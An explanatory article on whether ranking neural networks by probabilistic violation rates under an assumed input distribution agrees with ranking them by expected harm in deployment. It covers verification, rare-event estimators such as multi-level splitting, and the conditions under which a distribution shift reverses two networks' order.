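# Does Ranking Neural Networks by Robustness Agree with Ranking Them by Harm in Deployment?

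## What does the violation probability measure, and what is it compared with?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts until the function fits a collection of examples. Robustness is the extent to which a network keeps giving acceptable answers when its inputs change. One way to measure it is to choose a probability distribution over inputs and estimate how often an input from that distribution makes the network break a stated rule. This frequency is called the violation probability, and lower is better. Networks can be ranked from safer to less safe by their violation probability, but it is an open question whether those ranked safer also do less damage once people use them.

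### Classifiers, perturbations and yes-or-no answers

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier takes an image's pixel brightnesses, computes a score for each category, and picks the category with the highest score. A perturbation is a small change to the input, such as slightly brightening some pixels and darkening others. Researchers usually limit the change in each pixel to at most ε, called the perturbation radius. A perturbation too faint for a person to notice can change the classifier's answer, and researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example.

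A rule such as "the label stays the same for every image within the radius" is a property, and an input that breaks it is a violation. Formal verification tries to prove whether any violation exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an influential tool for this. The tool searches for an input that satisfies both the network's equations and the negation of the property. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Because the search stops at the first violation, whether it is the only one or one of billions, the tool gives a yes-or-no answer and does not count violations.

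The search can also be very slow, since the problem is NP-complete (no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow). Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove one property of an aircraft controller for 41 networks, and it timed out on four more. Tools have improved a great deal since. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, three tools each settled all 186 queries about that controller, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. On 200 harder queries about small photographs in 100 categories, the best tool settled 80%. This progress weakens the old complaint that verification cannot handle realistic networks. It does not address the complaint about information, because the 47 controller queries that were "violated" would get the same verdict whether the failures were common or extremely rare.

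### The definition

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed to replace the question "is there a violation?" with "how probable is one?". Besides the network itself, their measure needs two things. The property function s takes an input x and returns a number that is zero or more when the network breaks the property on x, and negative otherwise. The input model p is a probability distribution over the inputs under consideration. The violation probability is then

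I = P(s(X) ≥ 0), where X is a random input from p.

The violation probability is I = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx. The term 1{s(x) ≥ 0} equals 1 where the input x violates the property and 0 elsewhere, and the input model p weights each part of the violation set. If p is uniform, I is the fraction of the region's volume that the violation set fills. The network and the property determine the violation set, but the analyst chooses p.

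Later work often reports 1 − I and calls it probabilistic robustness, as *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) does.

Webb and colleagues introduce the idea with two examples. One, taken from Katz and colleagues, is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 small networks totaling under three megabytes can replace the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Engineers specified ten properties. Two concern an intruder directly ahead and require that the network never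 advise "clear of conflict".

To put that rule in the new form, let s be the lowest score among the four turning advisories minus the score of "clear of conflict". Then s is at least zero exactly when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score or ties for it. I is the share of random encounters, drawn from the region the rule covers, in which the network's advisory would let the aircraft carry on towards the intruder.

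Webb and colleagues describe violations of the ten properties as events that cause collisions. In Reluplex, however, thirty-five networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, explaining that the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. A low violation probability for that property would therefore have been of very little use.

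The other example is a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. Let z_i(x) be the network's score for digit i, and let c be its answer on the unaltered image. The property function is

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of (z_i(x) − z_c(x)),

the lead of the best rival over the original answer. Suppose the network scores an unaltered 7 at 4.1 for "7" and 3.8 for "1", its closest rival. Then s = −0.3. If a perturbation moves those scores to 3.9 and 4.0, s = +0.1 and the altered image is a violation. For the input model, Webb and colleagues suggest making every image within the radius equally likely. In practice each pixel then moves up or down independently of its neighbours, which looks like faint static. It does not look like blur, glare or a tilted camera.

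This score describes one image. Comparing whole networks requires averaging the score over many images, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) does explicitly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 229 trained models, averages only over the test images that a network classifies correctly before any perturbation.

### What the measure promises, and where an adversary breaks it

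Webb and colleagues make two claims for their measure. One is that it shows how robust a network is, whereas verification shows only whether a violation exists. This seems right, and their experiments show why the difference matters. Of 500 properties of a small car-collision network, 172 have violations. For eight of those 172, ten billion random inputs produced no violations, yet a formal verifier would give the same result for all 172.

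The other claim is that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the violation probability is below a threshold. The example given is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. No such network will be perfect, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy it. This claim depends much more on the input model being realistic. A violation probability of one in a million under uniform static does not mean one error per million images on the road, so it is unclear what a threshold on that probability implies about the error rate on the road.

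Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity of violations offers little reassurance when someone chooses inputs to cause failure, because the attacker will go straight to the violations. The distance to the nearest counterexample then matters instead. The violations may even occupy a region with probability exactly zero under p, so that I = 0 for a network that an attacker can fool.

Adversarial robustness is designed for that situation. It is the share of inputs for which no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer, and researchers estimate it by running strong attacks and counting the inputs whose answers don't change. It can differ greatly from probabilistic robustness on the same network. PRBench tested a ResNet-18 (a common mid-sized image network) with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network scored 0.0% under AutoAttack,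 a standard battery of attacks, but its probabilistic robustness under uniform noise of radius 0.03 was 97.64%. The two scores are consistent because almost every image has a violation nearby, but random noise almost never produces one.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, raised the first figure to 46.34% and the second to 99.63%. The first increase would be obvious to an attacker. For someone worried about sensor noise, violations would fall from about 24 in a thousand to about 4.

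The better measure depends on where the inputs come from. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for non-malicious settings, where a violation on a highly unlikely input may be acceptable. They want to measure robustness over the distribution that generates real inputs. Since that distribution is often unknown, they propose using a standard one instead, and expect still to learn something useful from it.

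### Practical harm

Practical harm is the expected damage from using a network. Let q be the distribution of inputs that the network meets in deployment, and let c(x, f(x)) be the severity of the consequences, in money, injuries or some other unit, when network f gives the answer f(x) on input x. Then

H = E[c(X, f(X)) · 1{f fails on X}], where X is a random input from q.

(Severity here means damage. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), an early paper on such scores, uses "adversarial severity" for something else, which concerns how far a perturbation must go to change the label.)

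The two formulas have the same shape, and they differ in three places.

| | Violation probability I | Practical harm H |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | p, which the analyst assumes | q, which deployment produces |
| What counts as a failure | s(x) ≥ 0, a break of the stated property | an answer that is wrong for the task |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | c(x, f(x)), its severity |

The two rankings must agree if p equals q, the property captures exactly the failures that matter, and every failure does the same amount of harm, because H is then a constant times I. They can also agree when these conditions don't hold. For example, if one network is better everywhere, the two networks can keep their order even under quite a poor input model.

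The digit property compares the network's answer on a perturbed image with its answer on the original, so a network that reads a 7 as a 1 under every perturbation, and also on the original, has a violation probability of zero on that image. PRBench leaves such images out to avoid giving credit for them, so ordinary mistakes do not affect its score, although they do count toward H.

Harm is the failure rate multiplied by the average severity of a failure. A network that fails once in 1,000 uses at an average cost of $100 does more harm (10 cents per use) than one that fails three times in 1,000 at $10 (3 cents). Webb and colleagues remark that the input model could also reflect that some violations are more damaging than others. If severity depends only on the situation x, and the property matches the failures, choosing p(x) proportional to c(x) · q(x) makes the violation probability I equal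 to H divided by a constant that is the same for every network. Ranking by I then gives the same order as ranking by H, but I is no longer a frequency that can be compared with a risk threshold.

The trick fails when severity depends on which wrong answer the network gives. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is worse than misreading it as a give-way sign, so two networks that fail on the same sign can do different amounts of damage, and no single p can express that difference. Severity also depends on the rest of the system. Zhao (2025) argues in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that safety is a property of whole systems, including their backups and human oversight, and considers how to rigorously derive the system's risk from the network's score an open research question.

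### When do two rankings agree?

A score can misstate failure rates and still rank networks correctly. If a test understates every network's failure rate by a factor of ten, it is useless for checking a threshold, but someone choosing one of four candidates to deploy will still pick the right one. Only errors that affect some networks more than others can change the choice. Rankings already influence advice. PRBench has a public leaderboard, and Zhang and colleagues cautiously hypothesize from its comparisons that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness.

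Rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Take four invented networks:

| Network | Violation probability | Rank | Harm per 1,000 uses | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1 | $30 | 2 |
| B | 0.2% | 2 | $10 | 1 |
| C | 0.5% | 3 | $40 | 3 |
| D | 2.0% | 4 | $90 | 4 |

Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d between each network's two ranks. With n networks and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). Here the differences are −1, 1, 0 and 0, so Σd² = 2 and the coefficient is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of networks. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree on one (A and B), so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

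A buyer who goes by the violation probability picks A, which does three times the harm of B, even though both coefficients are fairly high. If C and D had been swapped instead, both coefficients would have been the same, but the buyer would have chosen correctly. Four networks are also too few to support a conclusion. Of the 24 possible orders, four give a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 or more, so a random order would do so one time in six.

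How well the two rankings agree also depends on which networks are compared. For the ten training methods that PRBench compares on the ResNet-18, the Spearman correlation between AutoAttack score and probabilistic robustness at radius 0.03 is about 0.3, with tied networks sharing a rank. Without the three methods that score zero under AutoAttack, it falls to about −0.9. Among the remaining seven, the method with the best probabilistic robustness (99.68%) has the worst AutoAttack score (44.01%). Those seven differ by less than half a percentage point in probabilistic robustness, so their order may be partly noise. But a buyer with any concern about attackers would have rejected the other three at the start and would be choosing among these seven.

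## How is the violation probability estimated, and can it separate two networks?

The integral that defines the violation probability I has no usable formula for a realistic network, so analysts have to approximate it. In the simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, they draw N inputs from the input model, run the network on each one, and report the fraction that violate the property. This estimate is correct on average, and the method is sufficient when violations are common.

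### Why plain sampling fails for rare violations

With N independent inputs, the estimate has a standard error of √(I(1 − I)/N). Dividing by I gives the relative standard error, which for small I is close to

1/√(N · I).

N · I is the expected number of violations in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations, however rare they are. That takes about 100,000 inputs if I is one in a thousand, and about 100 million if I is one in a million.

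Ranking two networks can take more inputs than this. Suppose their violation probabilities are 1.0 and 1.2 in a million. If each is tested on 100 million inputs, the first should produce about 100 violations and the second about 120, but the difference between the counts has a standard error of about 15. The worse network would rank above the better one roughly 9% of the time.

A sample with no violations gives an estimate of zero, so a network with a true violation probability of 10⁻¹⁰ can tie with one at 10⁻³⁰. Even when ten billion inputs produced no violations in the car-collision tests, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation probability is below about three in ten billion.

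### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which builds on a 1951 paper by Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris about particle transmission. The property function s measures how close an input comes to a violation, so the method can approach s = 0 through a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. With L₀ = −∞,

I = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K, where P_k = P(s(X) ≥ L_k given that s(X) ≥ L_{k−1}).

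If the levels are close together, each P_k is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw N inputs from the input model.
2. Compute s for each and sort the results. Set the next level at the value that the top fraction ρ of the inputs reach, or at zero if that value is positive.
3. Take the share of inputs at or above the level as the estimate of P_k, and multiply the running product by it. If the level is zero, the product is the final estimate.
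4. If the product has dropped below a preset threshold, P_min, stop and return zero.
5. Discard the inputs below the level and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
6. Move every copy M times by small random steps, then return to step 2.

The moves in step 6 matter because the copies are duplicates, and the next estimate needs inputs spread over the whole region above the level. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm spreads them in the right proportions. It proposes a step from x to x′ and accepts it with probability

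min{1, γ(x′)g(x | x′) / (γ(x)g(x′ | x))}.

Here g is the distribution of proposed steps, and γ(x) equals p(x) above the level and zero below it. If p is uniform and each step is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, the ratio is either 1 or 0, so the sampler takes the step unless the step would leave the perturbation radius or drop below the level.

The threshold in step 4 is for networks that have no violations. Without it, the levels would keep rising forever and never reach zero.

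Take the handwritten 7 from the earlier example, which had s = −0.3 before any perturbation. Let N be 10,000 and ρ be 0.1, and suppose the true violation probability is near one in a million. A run might look like this (the levels are invented):

| Round | Level | Inputs at or above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
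| 4 | −0.09 | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.04 | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,300 | 0.0000013 |

In the sixth round, the 1,000th-highest value of s is positive, so the level becomes zero. Of the 10,000 inputs, 1,300 are violations, and the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.13, or 1.3 in a million.

If the inputs in each round were independent, each factor would have a relative variance of (1 − P_k)/(N · P_k). Adding these variances gives a relative standard error of about 7% for the product. The estimates for two networks would need to differ by about 20% before their order was reasonably reliable.

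The method needs many more runs of the network than its sample size of 10,000 suggests. With M = 1,000, the five rounds of moves in this example require 50 million runs, and plain sampling would reach the same precision with about 150 million. The saving becomes very large only for much rarer events. At a probability of 10⁻¹², splitting would take about 110 million runs and plain sampling about 100 trillion, because the number of runs splitting needs grows with the number of levels and hence with the logarithm of the probability.

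### How well it worked in Webb and colleagues' tests

The collision network was small enough for formal verification to determine which of the 500 properties have violations. Webb and colleagues ran splitting with 10,000 inputs per level, ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 moves. It found violations for all 172 properties that have them, including the eight that plain sampling missed, and returned zero for the other 328. A typical run took about three seconds, compared with about three minutes for ten billion plain samples. A positive estimate comes with inputs that break the property, which prove that a violation exists, but an estimate of zero does not by itself prove that there are none.

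In theory, the estimate is unbiased if the moves produce perfectly fresh inputs, and a larger ρ reduces its variance. In the experiments, a larger ρ biased the estimates for the rarer violations, and the number of moves mattered much more at ρ = 0.25 or 0.5 than at 0.1. Changing N from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference, which suggests that the quality of the moves mattered more than the sample size. This comparison covered only properties with violation probabilities above about three in ten million, where plain sampling gave reliable estimates to compare against.

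The image experiments used uniform noise and checked splitting against plain sampling in the same way:

| Images | Network | Plain samples per estimate | Time, plain | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | DenseNet, about 2 million weights | 5 million | about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

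The estimates fell smoothly to very small probabilities as the radius shrank, and they agreed with plain sampling wherever it was feasible. On MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves. The DenseNet was so large that only 300 inputs fitted in memory at once.

These are good results for a general-purpose method, but the independent check is unavailable for the rarest events, where splitting is indispensable. For those events, the evidence is that the estimates stabilized as M increased and that repeated runs agreed with each other, which does not rule out a bias shared by all the runs.

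### Slow mixing and false zeros

A random step in a space of hundreds of pixels is seldom useful. If the copies stay close to their parents, the sample doesn't spread properly over the region above the level, a problem statisticians call slow mixing. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) showed in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* that slow mixing can make splitting estimates much too low. They note that rare-event estimates generally tend to be low because their errors have a long tail on the high side, with most runs falling below the true value and a few far above it.

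Their remedy uses the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which s rises fastest and which neural-network software computes quickly. Hard levels provide no gradient to follow, so Tit and colleagues replace them with a smooth weight, exp(−βV(x)), where V(x) is the amount by which s falls short of zero. At β = 0 every input has weight 1, and as β grows the weight concentrates on the violations. The probability is again a product of factors that are easier to estimate, but the moves now follow the gradient. This estimator is "white-box" because it needs access to the network's internals, whereas splitting needs only the outputs.

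On a linear model whose failure probability they could calculate exactly, the gradient brought little advantage at 10⁻⁶ once both kinds of method had enough runs. At 10⁻¹² it clearly helped. On an MNIST digit with noise of radius 0.15, the reference value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Splitting approached it only with 500 or more moves per level, and the gradient method needed ten. This leaves Webb and colleagues' own MNIST results in fairly good shape, since they had used up to 1,000 moves, but it is a warning to anyone who cuts the moves to save time. (The reference came from a long run of the gradient method itself, so it isn't a fully independent standard.)

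Splitting did worse on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For one image, the reference value was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, about one failure in 90 million, but splitting returned zero even at the largest settings that Tit and colleagues tried. A ranking based on that estimate would have tied the network for first place with one that never fails.

Low estimates can distort the ranking unless they are low by the same factor for every network, and there is no reason to expect that. How well the sampler mixes depends on the shape of the region above each level, which differs from network to network. A network whose violations lie in small, scattered pockets could look safer than another merely because the sampler has trouble finding them.

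### Other estimators

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that produces many violations, then weights each one to correct for the distortion. Webb and colleagues avoided it because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. Results since then are mixed. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) reports a more than 600-fold efficiency gain in estimating how often a traffic-sign classifier errs. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to find where to sample. Their estimates are accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the method depends on the attacks succeeding and cannot handle images as large as ImageNet's.

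Some methods test whether the failure probability is below a critical level. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, do this with splitting and give guarantees that hold for finite samples. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, also use hypothesis testing, and warn that approximate methods can miss critical violations and so overstate robustness. Such a test suits a regulator enforcing a limit, but it is less useful to a buyer choosing between two networks that both pass, because it doesn't show which has the lower failure probability.

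For small networks, the violation probability can be bounded without sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) divides the input region into boxes and computes limits on the network's output over each box. The algorithm adds the probability of any box that consists entirely of violations to a lower bound on I, and subtracts the probability of any box that provably contains none from an upper bound, which starts at one. It keeps dividing the undecided boxes, and the two bounds close in on the true value. In a case study with the ACAS Xu aircraft controller, this took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

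If the bounds for two networks don't overlap, their order is certain under the chosen input model, which no sampling method can guarantee. But the input model must allow a formula for the probability of any box. The problem is also #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting every solution to a problem whose solutions are easy to check. Even an MNIST digit has 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

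*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to simulated drives instead of single networks. The method discards the drives that stay furthest from breaking a traffic rule and re-simulates the others from a point partway through. Zhao still lists a proper benchmark of the estimators among the field's open questions.

### What does the extra precision buy?

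Estimating very small violation probabilities accurately adds little to a ranking of whole image classifiers. Tit and colleagues observe that the least robust inputs dominate an average over many images, so plain sampling is good enough to estimate that average. If 9,999 of 10,000 test images have a violation probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and one has 1%, the average is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from that one image. An error of a factor of a million on the others would barely change the average.

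The CIFAR-10 figures from Zhang and colleagues show a milder form of this. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an average violation probability of 0.37%. Fewer than 1% of the images have a violation probability above 10%, but they account for at least a quarter of the total.

The number of images limits the ranking at this level. That network classifies 8,383 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Even 100 noisy copies of each would bring the error due to random noise below 0.01 percentage points. But the images are a sample of the photographs the test could have used, which can add a standard error of up to about 0.07 points. Among the seven networks that keep some adversarial robustness, the best six lie within 0.15 points of each other, and the top two are 0.05 points apart. Using the same images for every network removes part of the error, since networks often fail on the same difficult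 pictures. Even so, the top networks look nearly tied, and a better rare-event estimator would not separate them.

Splitting is more useful when the comparison concerns one image or one safety rule. In that case, I is a single number, and splitting can often distinguish two networks even when their values of I are tiny. The remaining ties are between networks whose estimates fall below P_min, because they all receive zero. Lowering P_min breaks some of these ties but takes more rounds.

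Webb and colleagues set P_min at exp(−250), about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, when they tracked a network through robust training. With that setting, the method could rank a network with a violation probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ as more robust than one with 10⁻⁴⁰. But neither network would be at all likely to have failed even once under the assumed distribution if both had processed a billion inputs every second since the Big Bang. The ranking can matter in practice only if networks with a smaller violation probability under this noise also fail less often under other, harsher conditions. That may be true, but an accurate estimate of I is not evidence that they do.

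Estimating I accurately does not show that I is the right quantity to estimate. Even the guaranteed bounds of Boetius and colleagues hold only for the distribution the analyst supplied. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence by searching a set of admissible noise distributions for the one that gives the network the highest violation probability. This gives a cautious estimate, but someone still has to decide which distributions are admissible.

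The choice of noise radius can change the violation probability far more than estimation error does. In the MNIST experiments of Tit and colleagues, widening the radius from 0.15 to 0.18 raised the reference probability from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, a factor of about 600 million.

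## When can a change of input model reverse the order of two networks?

Whether a change of input model reverses the order of two networks depends on which inputs each network fails on. The main results follow from the definition of I in a few lines, and similar results appear in published work on ordinary software, medical statistics and decision theory.

### When no input model can reverse the order

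Let V_A and V_B be the violation sets of networks A and B. Network A is at least as safe as B under every input model exactly when V_A is a subset of V_B.

To see why, suppose that V_A lies inside V_B. Then B fails on every input on which A fails, so I(A) ≤ I(B) for every p. If V_A does not lie inside V_B, there is some input x on which A fails and B does not, and an input model that always produces x gives I(A) = 1 and I(B) = 0. Spreading the probability over a region where only A fails is less artificial and has the same effect, provided the region has some volume.

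One direction of this result is already known for computer programs. In *Programming Without Refinement*, Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018) call one program "more-correct" than another if it meets the specification on every input where the other does, and they point out that it is then more reliable under any probability distribution. The one-line argument above gives the converse. In one of their examples, neither program is more-correct than the other. The task is to take a whole number s and return a value between s² and s³. Returning s unchanged works only for 0 and 1, and the formula 2s³ − 3s² + 2 works only for 1 and 2, so which program is more reliable depends on whether 0 or 2 comes up more often.

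If a verifier proves that A has no violations within the perturbation radius of an image, V_A is empty there, and no noise within that radius can make A violate the property more often than B. Exact nesting is a strict requirement for two imperfect image networks, since A would have to satisfy the property on every input where B does. For small networks, a verifier could check this by searching for an input on which A violates the property and B does not.

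### Inputs on which both networks fail cancel out

Subtracting one violation probability from the other removes the inputs on which both networks fail:

I(A) − I(B) = P(only A fails) − P(only B fails).

The table gives an invented example. In the last two columns, the extra probability comes from inputs that both networks handle correctly.

| | Input model | "Only A fails" 4 times as common | "Both fail" 10 times as common |
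|---|---|---|---|
| Only A fails | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Only B fails | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Both fail | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 |
| I(A) | 0.0011 | 0.0014 | 0.0101 |
| I(B) | 0.0013 | 0.0013 | 0.0103 |
| Safer network | A | B | A |

A change affecting three inputs in 10,000 is enough to put B ahead. It would be easy to miss, because a thousand deployment inputs would contain, on average, 0.4 from the critical region instead of 0.1. The much larger shift in the last column makes both networks fail roughly eight or nine times as often, but A still leads.

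The order reverses when the new input model raises the probability of the smaller disagreement region, relative to the larger, by a factor of more than 0.0003/0.0001 = 3. An analyst can estimate this threshold by running both networks on the same inputs and counting, for each network, the inputs on which only it fails. The two violation probabilities alone are not enough to calculate it.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, measured this kind of disagreement among 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet, counting ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs rather than violations under noise. For each pair, they computed the share of images that the less accurate classifier got right and the more accurate one got wrong. This share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

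Suppose two classifiers differ in accuracy by one percentage point, and the more accurate one fails on 5% of images that the other gets right. The less accurate one then fails on 6% that the first gets right. The order reverses if images in the 5% group become more than 1.2 times as common while those in the 6% group stay as common as before. With a gap of 20 points, the 5% group would have to become more than five times as common. A fairly small change of input model can therefore reverse two networks that are close in accuracy, but the change needed grows with the gap.

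### A sufficient condition for a stable order

Suppose no input is more than Λ times as common in deployment (density q) as under the input model, or less than λ times as common, so that λp(x) ≤ q(x) ≤ Λp(x) everywhere. Then A stays ahead whenever I(B)/I(A), computed under p, exceeds Λ/λ. The proof takes two lines:

1. Integrating over the violation sets gives I_q(A) ≤ Λ · I_p(A) and λ · I_p(B) ≤ I_q(B).
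2. If I_p(B)/I_p(A) > Λ/λ, then Λ · I_p(A) < λ · I_p(B), and so I_q(A) < I_q(B).

In the example, I(B)/I(A) is about 1.18, so this guarantee covers only very small shifts. Applying the same argument only to inputs where exactly one network fails gives a better guarantee, because the shared failures cancel. A then stays ahead whenever P(only B fails)/P(only A fails) exceeds Λ/λ, which raises the limit on Λ/λ from 1.18 to 3. For rare failures no better limit is possible, since a shift just beyond it can make A's failures likely enough to reverse the order.

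*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) draws a similar distinction between "interval dominance", which requires the worst case for one option to beat the best case for the other, and "maximality", which compares both options under the same distribution each time. Suppose the "both fail" region could have any probability from 0.001 to 0.01. A's violation probability then ranges from 0.11% to 1.01% and B's from 0.13% to 1.03%. The ranges overlap almost completely, but A is ahead by 0.02 percentage points under every distribution in this set. Worst-case scores such as the one in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* can also hide this kind of lead, because the search may find a different distribution for each network.

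Software engineers use a similar ratio to adjust safety claims. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculate an upper limit on the failure probability of a system that has completed a run of tests without failure, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They show that a mismatch between testing and use multiplies their approximate limit by the largest ratio of real to tested frequency.

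In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, which puts its probability of failure below about one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, cover a certain kind of demand. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real demands, the ratio of its real share to its test share is 51, and the limit rises to about 5% (4% by exact calculation). Adding 300 tests of that kind lowers the limit to about 0.2%. The largest ratio is enough for a safety claim about one system, but ranking two networks also requires the smallest, because the inputs that the worse network failed on in the test may be much rarer in deployment.

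### Why the guarantee is weak for images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose deployment adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each value, and the analyst's input model has the right kind of noise but makes it 10% too strong. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over inputs from q. With r = 1.1 as the ratio of the two noise scales, it is

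3,072 × (ln r + 1/(2r²) − 1/2) ≈ 26 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The logarithm of the density ratio has a standard deviation of only about 7 around this average. A typical deployment input is therefore around e²⁶, or 200 billion, times as likely under q as under p. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that such clustering around the divergence is fairly common in large systems.

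The uniform noise that Webb and colleagues suggest is no easier to handle. If the real radius is 10% larger than the assumed one, almost every deployment image has at least one pixel value outside the tested range. For those images p is zero, so no finite Λ exists.

Statisticians have met this problem when comparing treated and untreated patients. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) show that limits on the density ratio cap the divergence at a value that does not grow with the number of variables. If the ratio must stay between 1/2 and 2, the cap is 0.23 nats for the whole image. In the noise example, an error of about 0.9% in the scale would reach that cap. For two different Gaussians, no such limits exist, even in one dimension. Here q/p approaches zero far from the image, so λ = 0 and the guarantee never applies, however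 large A's lead is.

Large density ratios also make a ranking hard to correct after the test. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (2012) treats ranking classifiers in this situation as a reweighting problem and concludes that it can be solved. In principle, one weights each old test result by q(x)/p(x). But Chatterjee and Diaconis find that when the log ratios cluster, reweighting generally needs a sample of about e raised to the divergence, again around 200 billion in this example. For artificial noise, rerunning the test at the new scale is much simpler. Reweighting is more useful when the analyst cannot draw new inputs from q.

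### A failed guarantee does not mean a reversal

Nested violation sets are sufficient to preserve the order of two networks, but not necessary. Suppose that each network has a flat boundary between right and wrong answers near an image, at a distance of 4 times the assumed noise scale for A and 3.5 times for B. Under the input model, A fails on about 3 noisy copies in 100,000 and B on about 23. Under the weaker noise of deployment, A fails on about 0.5 in 100,000 and B on about 6. A fails less often at every noise scale because its boundary is further away. This would be true even if the two boundaries faced different directions, in which case the violation sets would not be nested.

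Averaging over images can break this pattern. Suppose A's boundaries lie at distances 2 and 6 from two images, while B's lie at 2.5 from both. At a noise scale of 1, A fails on 1.1% of noisy copies and B on 0.6%. At a scale of 2, A fails on 8.0% and B on 10.6%. The order reverses because the stronger noise makes B fail more often on both images, while A still rarely fails on the second. How often this happens with real networks has to be measured.

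In both examples the outcome depends on the probabilities of the disagreement regions, which can stay stable even when the density ratio at individual images has dozens of digits. Mania and Sra therefore define the closeness of two distributions using only the events on which classifiers differ. They compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had collected by imitating the original procedure. Every such event was between 0.69 and 1.38 times as common in ImageNetV2 as in ImageNet, give or take less than one percentage point. Ignoring that margin, Λ/λ is about 2.

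A ratio of 2 is still enough to reorder some classifiers. Mania and Sra constructed three classifiers with independent mistakes and accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Under a new distribution that stays within the measured limits, the accuracies become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the worst classifier overtakes the middle one. Real classifiers share more of their mistakes, which makes such swaps harder. This gives little reassurance about rare violations, because for an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the limits allow a change several times larger than the probability itself.

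### Which shifts are worth considering?

Gupta and Rothenhäusler propose a single number for how easily a finding could change. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, look for the distribution closest to p, in Kullback-Leibler divergence D, under which a chosen statistic becomes zero. The s-value is e^(−D), so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. They had quantities such as regression coefficients in mind, but the difference I(A) − I(B) also qualifies. If a is the probability that only A fails and b the probability that only B fails, their formula for averages gives

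s = 1 − (√b − √a)².

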